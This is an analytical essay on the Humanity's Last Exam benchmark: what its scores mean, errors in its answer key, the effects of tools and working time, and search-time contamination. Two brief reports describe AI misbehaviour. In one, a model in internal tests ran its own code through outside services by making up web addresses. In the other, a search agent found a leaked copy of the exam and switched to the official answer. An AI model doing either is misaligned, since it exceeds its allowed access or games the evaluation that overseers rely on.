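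Higher scores were available at the time. In February 2025, *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) reported that a system that searches the web had scored almost ten times as high as GPT-4o. Riemer and Peter reported 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026. The Texas A&M release itself reported around 40% to 50% for the newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Within weeks of the March headlines, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 56.8% without tools.

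The oldest scores are the least informative. Journalists most often repeated those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but the organisers had used all three models to filter questions for difficulty, so low scores were guaranteed. Saying that the models "failed" is also misleading, because HLE has no pass mark and no average human score for comparison.

ScienceBlog also took an early result as a sign that giving models more computing power to think with is not a path to expert-level knowledge. The *Nature* paper shows that accuracy rose with response length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. But the organisers had grouped responses by length, and models may well write more when a question is harder, so the long responses could have been wrong more often for that reason alone.

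These mistakes do not undermine Riemer and Peter's argument, because it never depended on low scores. They wrote that a model that aced the exam might still struggle with the work someone needs done, and a score of 74.2% does not refute that. Articles that used a score of 3% to reassure readers about human intelligence did depend on low scores, so the higher score weakens their argument.

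## Why some read rising scores as a step towards general intelligence

Other commentators have treated high scores as a sign that machines are approaching general intelligence. In January 2025, when HLE came out, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* wrote about the exam under the headline "When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out". The headline's warning was vague, but later coverage was more specific.

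### What people said and what journalists added

The following month, McKenna reported in *Fortune* that Hendrycks thought it would be safe to say humans had met their match on such questions once models scored above 50%. McKenna, not Hendrycks, added that the clock would presumably be ticking towards AGI. The article also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on how close AGI is, but neither quotation is about HLE.

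In the same article, Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest made the bolder forecast that models could saturate the exam within 12 months, "effectively surpassing expert-level technical knowledge and reasoning capability". Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported that the best score a year later was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

The Live Science headline continued that acing the exam "might point to the first signs of AGI", but the article quotes nobody who thinks so. Its text, by contrast, overstates the caution of the exam's makers. It reports that they consider a high score "in no way indicative" of AGI's arrival, but they wrote only that a high score alone would not suggest AGI. Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist at the University of Delaware who contributed a question, told the university that doing well on HLE is necessary but not sufficient for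 true intelligence. If he is right, a rising score is a limited step towards machine intelligence, because it meets one requirement and leaves open whether the others are met.

The GB News article *Artificial intelligence ready to score full marks* (Donaldson, 2026) is a plainer case of a headline that overstates its evidence, because the score in question was 45.9%.

### What laboratory leaders claimed

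Leaders of AI companies have often compared their models to people with advanced degrees. In June 2024, before HLE existed, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, predicted "PhD-level intelligence" (Fortune, 2025).

Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, has said that the idea for the exam came from a conversation in which Musk dismissed MMLU's questions as undergraduate level and asked for things a world-class expert could do. In July 2025 Musk used HLE to promote xAI's new model, Grok 4. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the model scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools, while Grok 4 Heavy, which has several AI agents work on each problem, scored 44.4%.

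Musk called Grok 4 "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", Engadget reported. That standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a chemistry student usually knows little about classics, so a model with modest ability in every field could beat any one student across all of them. The xAI team also said that on academic questions the model was "better than PhD level in every subject", according to Built In's *Elon Musk’s xAI Debuts Grok 4, Claims Major Performance Gains*. That would require the model to beat chemists at chemistry and classicists at classics, which a total score of 25.4% or even 44.4% cannot show.

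Musk admitted that Grok 4 "lacks common sense" and had not yet invented new technologies or discovered physical laws, but he presented these limitations as temporary, according to Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4*.

### Researchers who say AGI is already here

In a comment for *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued for a much stronger claim, that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson describes their reasoning in an article for the university.

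The four scholars judge models as we judge people, by looking for increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve. The scholars think leading models have reached the expert tier. They argue that AGI does not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no single person has either.

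Johnson does not mention HLE. Its scores would be useful evidence of PhD-level problem solving, but not of the creative and practical reasoning that the same tier also requires.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the four, criticizes them for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters for HLE because someone could accept that a model reasons well in many fields, and call that a kind of general intelligence, without thinking that it matches people in everything "AGI" usually covers.

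Similar arguments predate HLE. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed a form of general intelligence because it could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

### The case from the exam itself

One good argument for general intelligence is that a single system now answers expert questions across more than a hundred subjects, which no person can do. Contributors had to write original questions, and the organisers removed those that a quick search could answer, so memory of published answers cannot explain every success. Many questions also take several steps of reasoning. In under two years, the best score rose from 8% to 74.2% (the latter with tools), without anyone building a separate model for each subject. A general ability to reason would explain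 these results more simply than a hundred unrelated skills that happened to improve together.

A high score on HLE requires knowledge across many subjects, even though the exam leans towards mathematics. Mathematics, physics and computer science make up 60% of the exam. A model that answered all of those questions correctly would still need more than a third of the rest, which range from medicine to classics, to reach 74.2%.

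The implications of this breadth are less clear. People rarely master several fields because each takes years of study, so a person who mastered a hundred would be extraordinary. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read, and their wide knowledge may simply reflect that. Scores in different subjects are also not fully separate pieces of evidence. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that most academic subjects clustered around one common trait in language models, with mathematics and physics the clearest exceptions. This fits the idea of a general academic ability, but it also means that success in one more subject may add little new evidence.

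A newly written question can also test facts that are already well documented. Live Science quotes an HLE question that asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. A model can answer it by recalling each ancestor in turn. With tools, it can also search for much longer than the organisers allowed when they checked whether answers were easy to find. Scores without tools are therefore better evidence of ability, although newer models may have been trained on the public questions.

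Summer Yue, then director of research at Scale AI, said in the company's launch announcement that the exam required "precise, multi-step logical reasoning". Some questions clearly do. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* includes a computer science question about a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two markers start at the ends of one line. At each step, a random process picks one marker and moves it to a random neighbour of the other marker's point. The task is to identify which of five classes of graph guarantee that all possible placements of the markers eventually become equally likely, wherever the markers start.

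A solver can begin by noticing that each move is exactly as likely as its reverse, so if all placements are equally likely at one moment, they stay equally likely. The solver must then check whether the markers can get from any placement to any other. They cannot if the graph is in separate pieces. They also cannot if it is bipartite, meaning its points form two groups and every line runs between them, because each marker then always stays in its own group. The right class is therefore the connected graphs that are not bipartite. Remembering facts about graphs would help, but the solver still has to apply them to an unfamiliar process.

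This question is worth one mark, the same as the one about Jason, and a model has a one-in-five chance of guessing the answer.

The fact that a question defeated the models of 2024 does not prove that it needs deep reasoning either. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025), a contributor recalls asking models for hyperfactorials, which are products of the form

$$1^1 \times 2^2 \times 3^3 \times \cdots \times n^n.$$

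Every model failed one submitted question that used fairly low numbers, but the human reviewers rejected it as too simple. A model that can run code could answer it in a moment. If any questions like this got through, part of the rise in scores would reflect better arithmetic.

The use of one model for all subjects is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seems, because developers can give that model specialist training in many subjects. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test abstract reasoning, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence. He said that with enough training data, developers can make a model skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to reason.

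### Many subjects but few kinds of task

Even if the ability behind the scores is general across subjects, it might not be general across tasks. A model that translates a Palmyrene inscription and counts the tendons attached to a hummingbird's bone needs very different knowledge for each question, but it does much the same thing both times. It reads a complete problem, works out a short answer and stops.

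Breadth of tasks is the range of work a system can do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and shop in which AI managers have to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. Running a café takes little graduate-level knowledge, but the manager has to notice problems nobody has written down as questions, decide which to deal with first, and remember next week what a supplier promised today. A model could do well on HLE and still do these things badly, and many good café managers would get almost nothing right on the exam.

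Researchers at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction in defining levels of AGI. They look for competence at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including ones that require a system to monitor its own thinking. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, as of their 2025 update they classed current systems as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties. They cite HLE as a useful benchmark for one of them, problem solving. They find large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Adding more academic subjects to HLE would not fill those gaps.

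The San Diego scholars could fairly reply that an intelligent person need not be able to run a café, since no single task should decide whether something is intelligent. But their own expert tier includes practical reasoning, so they too need evidence from outside the exam.

### Which conclusion follows

The scores best support the conclusion that leading models have broad expert knowledge, meaning that they can answer specialist questions in many fields. The scores are also some evidence that models have a general ability to reason about well-defined academic problems. Questions like the one about the graph are hard to answer reliably by recall, although the total score does not show how many of them a model solved by reasoning.

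Rising scores do not establish that a model is AGI, even under a definition that some of the exam's organisers, including Phan and Mazeika, helped to write. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten areas worth 10 points each and gives GPT-5 a total of 57. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and 9 for general knowledge, but none for storing new long-term memories, which includes recalling an address that a user mentioned earlier in the day.

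GPT-5 scored only 25.3% on HLE. A model could go from there to a perfect score and gain no points for mathematics and at most one for general knowledge, because the definition counts only knowledge that most well-educated people have come across. Better reasoning could add up to three more. The other 39 missing points are mostly for abilities that HLE hardly tests, such as long-term memory, speed and understanding sound. Newer models would presumably score higher than GPT-5 under this definition, but not because they have more of the specialist knowledge that HLE tests.

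The consultancy Forrester also looked beyond academic knowledge when it concluded that AGI exists. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* bases this conclusion mainly on two abilities of OpenAI's Astra, which can learn while it works through an ARC benchmark and can clarify a user's goals through conversation. Forrester concedes that the learning "dies with the run". HLE tests neither ability, because each question stands alone and the model cannot ask the examiner to clarify it.

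## What a given percentage on the exam means

HLE's organisers, its critics and the people who see AGI approaching all quote the same percentages, but these are harder to interpret than marks on a school exam. School exam questions cover a syllabus, other pupils have sat the same paper, and the mark scheme is nearly always right. None of this is true of HLE, so readers need to know more about HLE before they can say whether a score of 74% is high.

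### How the difficulty filter lowered the first scores

HLE accepted questions only if the leading models of 2024 failed them, so those models were bound to score badly. Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions and the organisers try them all on one model. The model answers 8,000 correctly, and the organisers discard those. The model then scores 0% on an exam made of the remaining 2,000, even though it answered 80% of the submitted questions correctly.

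*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got past the filter, or fewer than one in five. The exam therefore came from the small part of the experts' material that models found hardest. That doesn't mean each model could answer the other four-fifths, because a correct answer from any one model was enough to stop an exact-match question, and contributors may have tried several versions of the same question.

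Suppose, in the same example, that a newer model can still answer the 8,000 discarded questions and also answers 500 of the 2,000 on the exam. Its exam score rises from 0% to 25%, while its score on all the submitted questions rises from 80% to 85%. A model that got 74.2% on the exam would have answered about 95% of all the submissions. Both ways of counting are correct. The exam score is more useful for telling strong models apart, which is what the organisers wanted, but it makes the older model look almost ignorant. Ratios between exam scores are also meaningless. GPT-5's 25.3% is more than nine times GPT-4o's 2.7%, but that is no reason to think GPT-5 knows nine times as much.

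Models that the organisers did not use in the filter also have an advantage over those that they did. For example, two equally good models might each fail 2,000 of the 10,000 submissions but have only 1,500 of those failures in common. If the organisers filter with one of them, the other will score 25% on the resulting exam.

The organisers limited this effect by filtering with models from three companies, and it was probably small. Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, scored 7.8%, about the same as the 8.0% scored by o1, which was used in the filter. If the filter had mainly picked out weaknesses specific to the models it used, a new model should have scored much higher. The advantage of being new therefore cannot explain much of the later rise to 50% and beyond.

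### Why the first scores were not zero

Models can answer the same question differently each time, which is why even the models in the filter scored slightly above zero. Suppose that, of the 10,000 submissions, a model always gets 8,000 right, never gets 1,000 right, and gets each of the last 1,000 right one time in ten. The filter discards the 8,000 and about 100 of the last 1,000, which leaves 1,900 questions. When the model takes the exam, it will get about 90 of these right and score 4.7%. It can do this without having improved because it gets another chance at questions it sometimes gets right.

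Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can raise a score. These questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each, so a program that picked options at random and left everything else blank would average at most 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored below that, at 2.7%, 4.1% and 4.6%. The organisers note that models can do worse than chance on these questions. That makes sense, because the filter favoured questions whose wrong options the models had chosen.

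A rise from 3% to 5% could come from luck, or from a model having a slightly weaker bias toward the wrong options. For this reason, the organisers discount small changes near zero and describe the models' true minimum ability as an open question.

Chance matters higher up the scale as well. If the questions are a random sample of possible questions, the 95% margin of error on a score is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

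where $p$ is the score as a fraction and $n$ is the number of questions. For a score of 74.2% on 2,500 questions, this comes to about 1.7 points either way. On the makers' leaderboard, Scale Labs counts one model as better than another only if the ranges around the two scores do not overlap. By that rule, five models with scores from 44.3% to 46.5% share second place, although a list sorted by score would put them in order. The margin takes no account of mistakes in the official answers or differences in tools.

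### The missing human score

According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, low scores highlight a gap between models and "the expert human frontier". But neither the main text nor the methods section gives a score for people. The organisers infer the gap from the fact that the experts who wrote the questions knew the answers, while the models mostly answered incorrectly.

Some websites report that human experts score about 90%. That figure means little unless we know who took the exam, which questions they answered and whether they could look things up. It is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' own checks, in which experts disputed 15.4% of the official answers. Experts who answered every question correctly could reach 90% only if at least a third of the disputed official answers were right.

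The students' audit of sample questions before release was the closest the organisers came to a human test. The students reported any errors to the organisers and the question's author, and all three discussed them until they agreed. The organisers published the audit's disagreement rate, but not how many questions the students could answer unaided.

"Expert level" could refer to at least three different scores. One is the score experts would get if they each answered only the questions they wrote, which would be close to 100% because they also wrote the answer key. A model could match that score only by agreeing with nearly a thousand specialists on almost every question, including those they got wrong.

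One person taking the whole exam would score far lower. Suppose a mathematician answers 60% of the mathematics questions correctly, which would be impressive given how many branches mathematics has, and guesses on the multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Mathematics is 41% of the exam, so this person would get about 25 percentage points from it and perhaps 3 more from guessing. The total, about 27% or 28%, is only slightly above GPT-5's score in August 2025.

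The most useful comparison would be with a panel of specialists answering questions in their own fields that other people wrote. They would presumably score below the people who wrote the questions, because some questions depend on the writer's own experiments or on a paper that few people remember, but nobody can say how far below without testing them. A random sample of 200 questions would be enough to estimate the panel's score to within about seven points. The main difficulty would be finding the right specialist for each question. To compare the panel with Claude Fable 5.2, the organisers would also have to let the specialists search the web and run code.

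A score of 74.2% is almost certainly higher than any one person could achieve, and it is lower than the question writers would score on their own questions. We don't know whether a panel of specialists would score higher or lower, so whether models have reached expert level on HLE depends on which experts are meant.

### How many answers experts dispute

Some of the answers that the exam counts as correct were likely to be wrong, because reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit that used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published literature. About 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers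 are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

"Incorrect or misleading" is broader than "wrong". An answer can conflict with the literature and still be right, especially if it comes from a contributor's unpublished experiments, and the organisers say they wanted some questions of that kind. Such an answer is still a problem for the exam, because a model that has learned the published answer would give that and lose the mark.

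The organisers replied to FutureHouse in the *Nature* paper. They reported a targeted peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which reviewers did not accept the answer key for about 18% of the sampled questions. This expert disagreement rate rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. The organisers consider this close to FutureHouse's method and result, so they attribute most of the difference to the rule for counting disputes.

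The rule can make a large difference. Suppose every answer is sound, but each reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of them. With three reviewers who err independently, at least one will object to about 14% of the questions. The organisers therefore have good reason to want several reviewers and a reply from the author. But their procedure could miss real errors, because authors have a reason to defend their questions and usually know more about the subject than the person objecting. The two procedures probably err in opposite directions, so 18% is best read as the result of a lenient check and 29% as the result of a strict one.

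The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam, based on the students' audit. If that estimate rests only on the second sample of 200 questions, its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The organisers removed confirmed errors after the release, so the true rate may have fallen since the audit.

The paper that introduced the exam reports that a 15.4% rate of disputed answers is in line with other well-known benchmarks. But errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. When the best model scored 8%, it failed so many questions that a few hundred errors in the key made little difference. Claude Fable 5.2 missed only 25.8% of the questions. If all the disputed answers are wrong and the model lost the mark on every one, they account for about 60% of its apparent failures.

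### Where the score ceiling lies

Someone who answered every question correctly would still lose marks wherever the key was wrong. The score ceiling is the highest score that such a flawless answerer could expect. If $d$ is the disagreement rate and $w$ is the share of disputed answers that really are wrong, the ceiling is

$$1 - d \times w.$$

With the organisers' estimate of 15.4% for $d$, the ceiling depends on how many of the disputed answers are wrong:

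| Disputed answers that are wrong | Score ceiling | 74.2% as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% |
| Half | 92.3% | 80% |
| All | 84.6% | 88% |

On the least favourable view of the answer key, Claude Fable 5.2 got about 88% of the marks a flawless answerer could get. This estimate assumes that the 15.4% holds for the whole public exam, that every disputed answer is wrong, and that the model never matches a wrong answer in the key.

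The assumption about the model is the most doubtful. A model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, or it may have seen the official answer, which is a form of contamination. Suppose it gave the official answer to a fifth of the questions where that answer is wrong. About 3 of its 74.2 points would then come from matching wrong answers, and it would have answered about 84% of the sound questions correctly.

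The ceiling is also uncertain. Even if every disputed answer is wrong, the margin of error on the 15.4% means the ceiling could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%. A score of 92% would therefore mean either that far fewer answers are wrong than that assumption implies, or that the model has somehow learned to give the wrong answers that the exam marks as correct.

### Checking all 2,500 questions

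The audits covered only samples or single subjects, but Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They work for the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen language models. Outside experts judged each question, its official answer and the written solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed the evidence and confirmed 668 questions without changes.

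Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and the in-house experts settled on final versions of 1,143 of them. The remaining 689 questions stayed uncertain.

Only 27% of the questions survived unchanged, but the other 73% are not necessarily wrong. Zhai and colleagues also repaired written solutions, which don't affect a model's score. They accepted a question only when they had positive evidence that it was sound. They limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answers reliably. They marked many questions in engineering and the humanities "uncertain" because they could not check them, so the error rate in those subjects is still largely unknown.

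The scores that Zhai and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how many faults affected the marks. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the questions where they had changed the problem or the answer, and by 10 points on all the text-only questions. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about $10/38$, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The results for the other models they list give between 24% and 29%.

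This quarter of the exam includes questions with unclear wording or faulty notation as well as those with wrong answers, so the team must have found wrong answers in less than a quarter of the exam. Some of the uncertain questions could also have wrong answers. The team's estimate is compatible with the organisers' 15.4% but cannot confirm it.

Some of the faults were plain mistakes. One mathematics question asked for the dimension of a space as a formula in $n$. Reviewers worked out the answer for small values of $n$ and found that the official formula was wrong. The correct formula is $n(n+1)/2$. A chemistry question relied on incorrect molecular masses, so its conditions contradicted each other.

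Other corrections are more debatable. One computer science question was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next token, and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the target accepts a token when the same model plays both parts. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently and round the results differently. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, since the probability of acceptance is

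$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the two probabilities are the same. The correction is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real hardware. A model that understood the subject perfectly could lose the mark under either version, depending on how it read the question.

### Why wrong answers got through the filter

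After the corrections, models did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1 got 29% of all the text-only questions right, but 43% of the repaired ones, up from 8% before the repairs. Many of the repaired questions must have been fairly easy but looked hard because the answer key was wrong.

The difficulty filter makes a high error rate likely, even if contributors were careful. Suppose that experts submit 10,000 questions and that 300 of them, or 3%, have a wrong answer on file. If a model can solve 80% of the 9,700 sound questions, the filter removes those and leaves 1,940. It also leaves nearly all of the 300 faulty ones, because a correct answer won't match the one on file. About 300 of the remaining 2,240 questions, or 13%, are then faulty. Expert review should remove some of them, but a five-minute check would miss many.

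The repair process may also have favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest corrections, although human experts made the final decisions. A wrong answer in the answer key was more likely to be noticed if the models disagreed with it than if they gave the same answer. The gain of about 8 to 12 points across the text-only exam may therefore be a somewhat high estimate of how much the faulty questions had lowered the scores.

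Faulty questions also make models look more overconfident than they are. If a model is 95% sure of a correct answer and the answer key is wrong, the exam counts the answer as a confident mistake. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the repaired questions and from 45% to 36% on the whole text-only exam. Models were probably less overconfident than the organisers reported, though a calibration error of 36% is still large.

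Models scored between about 8% and 20% on the repaired questions before the corrections. This is also relevant to the ceiling, because it suggests that models sometimes give the answer in a faulty key. Some of these matches will have been correct answers to badly worded questions, so the true rate at which models repeat the key's mistakes may be lower.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organisers intended HLE-Rolling for when models reach what they call the "noise ceiling" of the original exam. Scale Labs reports that the Center for AI Safety released the latest version on 17 September 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The Center also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

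The corrections and the replacements move scores in opposite directions. Suppose a model scores 70% on the original exam. Correcting the answer key might add 8 points. Replacing a tenth of the exam, all of which the model could answer, with questions it fails would subtract 10. The same model would then score 68%. Removing easy questions also repeats the effect of the original filter, since it lowers the scores of whichever models found them easy. A score on HLE-Rolling is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the version, and it is not a continuation of the original series.

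Half of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company gives each model one attempt at each question, without tools, and uses another language model to mark the answers. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, the highest among models whose weights can be downloaded now or will be soon.

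With only 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the top scores is about three points either way, so the ranges for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra overlap. Under the rule on the exam makers' leaderboard, the two would be tied.

Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond is not directly comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the original exam, because the models, the questions and the access to tools all differ. HLE-Diamond should have a higher ceiling than the original if the makers removed most of the faulty answers. Artificial Analysis does not give an error rate for HLE-Diamond in the announcement, so its ceiling cannot be calculated in the same way.

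The score also depends on how long a model works on its answers, which a single percentage doesn't show. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 68% on the exam at its highest effort setting. On Artificial Analysis' index of nine tests, it scored 58 at that setting and 35 at the lowest, which cost about a tenth as much per task.

Separating reasoning questions from knowledge questions is useful because the total score on the original exam combines them. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. This is evidence against the view that high scores come mainly from remembered facts, although the questions that the exam's makers classify as reasoning may also resemble material in the models' training data.

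### How much of the score comes from mathematics

A model's total score depends on the mix of questions. GPT-6 Astra's 64% on HLE-Diamond is the average of 78% on reasoning questions and 50% on the rest. If reasoning questions had made up 70% of the set instead of half, the same accuracy on each type would have given it a total of about 70%.

Mathematics has by far the greatest weight on the original exam. A model that answered every mathematics question correctly and every other question incorrectly would score 41%, more than Gemini 3 Pro's 38.3%, the best score listed on the exam's website for 2025. The organisers say they emphasised mathematics to test deep reasoning skills that apply in many academic fields. Whether skill in mathematics does carry over to other fields has to be tested, and the weighting is not evidence that it does.

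Two very different models can get the same total. A model that answers 90% of the mathematics questions and 30% of the rest scores about 55%, as does one that answers 40% of the mathematics questions and 65% of the rest. If all eight subject categories counted equally, the first would score about 38% and the second about 62%. Someone who wants help with proofs should prefer the first, and a hospital or a museum should probably prefer the second, but the total scores don't show this difference.

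The *Nature* paper includes a breakdown by category, which avoids this problem but has larger margins of error. Engineering makes up 4% of the exam, or about 100 questions. A model that answered half of them correctly would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so most differences between leading models in engineering would be too small to trust.

The exam's weighting toward mathematics matters less at high scores. A model that scores 74.2% must have got at least 56% of the marks outside mathematics, even if it answered every mathematics question correctly. It must also have got at least 37% of the marks in mathematics, even if it answered everything else correctly.

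## Whether scores rose through ability or through preparation for the test

A model's score on HLE can rise for four reasons: its knowledge and reasoning have improved, it spends longer on each question, it has tools such as web search, or it has been exposed to the questions before. Riemer and Peter, however, would attribute the rise in scores largely to developers preparing their models for the test.

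The best evidence that models know more and reason better would be a higher score on unseen questions of the same kind, without tools and with no more working time than earlier models had. The organisers have not published such a result. It is still possible to estimate how much the other three causes could have added to scores, and so how much of the rise they cannot explain.

### Longer working time

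Each step that a reasoning model writes out before it answers takes computing time. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports accuracy by response length for six such models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each doubling in length, whether from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens or from 8,000 to 16,000, came with roughly the same gain in accuracy. Beyond about 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell.

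The organisers conclude that a larger token budget is not always better. But accuracy could also fall with response length because models wrote most on the hardest questions. For example, a model might solve 40% of the moderately hard questions with 16,000 tokens and 10% of the very hard ones with 32,000. If it would have solved none of the very hard ones with 16,000, the extra tokens helped even though its longer responses were less accurate.

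A better test gives one model the same questions at several effort settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 charts the model's HLE accuracy from low effort to maximum. The company's main results come from the maximum setting.

Limits on how long models may work have become very generous. Anthropic allowed Claude Mythos Preview three million tokens, more than 180 times the length at which accuracy peaked in the organisers' analysis. Few questions can have needed that many, but the newest models do work at length. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model wrote 275 million tokens over the company's index of nine tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. It averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. The index includes long programming jobs, so an exam question presumably takes much less.

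Giving a model more working time is different from preparing it for the test. A student who solves more problems in three hours than in one still has to know how to solve them. But extra time complicates comparisons between a 2024 model and a 2026 model, because part of the gap may come from a larger time budget. Testers could measure that part by giving o1 the time budget of a 2026 model. It might gain little, since a model also needs the ability to use a long time well.

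### What tools add

The effect of tools is easier to measure, because a developer can test the same model with and without them. Anthropic has published both scores for several models. The scores for Mythos Preview come from the notes on its documentation, and the rest come from the September system card. The card's score for Fable 5 is slightly below the 59.0% that Labellerr gave in June.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
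|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Fable 5.1 gained the least, perhaps because a model that can answer more questions without searching has less to gain from search. But it also worked under tighter rules than Mythos Preview. It was limited to one million tokens and could open only web addresses that had already come up, for example in its search results. Anthropic restricted the addresses because it had found in internal tests that a model free to make them up could run its own code through outside services and send arbitrary web requests.

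Weaker models have gained more from tools. Grok 4, for example, gained 13 points in 2025.

Scores with and without tools measure different things. Without tools, a model has to rely on what it learned in training and what it can work out. With them, it can look for a paper on hummingbird anatomy, check a Palmyrene dictionary or write a program to do a long calculation, so the score also depends on how well it searches and judges sources. Researchers look things up too, and someone choosing an assistant may reasonably care more about the score with tools. The score without tools is a better guide to the model's own knowledge and reasoning.

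Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and the best score with tools rose from 65.0% to 74.2%. Both models had tools, so access to them cannot explain the nine-point rise, which could have come from better searching, better reasoning or a larger budget.

### Answers that turn up in a search

A model that can search the web may find the exam's answers there. NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes this from contamination of the training data, because it can happen even when a model is older than the test.

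Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often search agents retrieved copies of HLE while answering its questions. In May and June 2025, the Scale AI team gave the questions to three search agents from the company Perplexity and recorded every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any source was a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share datasets. The official copy there has access controls, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers.

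Each agent found such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the official answer and switched to the official one. Two of the agents were more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest, one by over 10 points and the other by 20.

Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which changes the total score by only half a point because they make up 3.4% of the exam. Even if all of them had gone from wrong to right, the total would have risen by only 3.4 points.

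The true effect may have been larger, because the researchers looked only for Hugging Face addresses containing "hle" and would have missed a copy on a blog. So they also limited the agents to pages from before the exam's release. Scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, which gained most from searching, but stayed well above scores without search. Much of the benefit of search therefore seems to come from pages too old to have copied the exam, although Perplexity's date filter misses some undated pages.

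The problem may have been smaller for the companies with the highest scores. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's previews.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers beyond Hugging Face. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, on 149 medical questions from HLE. It answered 23 correctly without search and 37 with it. Another language model checked whether the pages the agent had read contained both the question and the answer, and found three such cases. Leaked answers could account for at most three of the 14 extra correct answers, unless the checker missed some.

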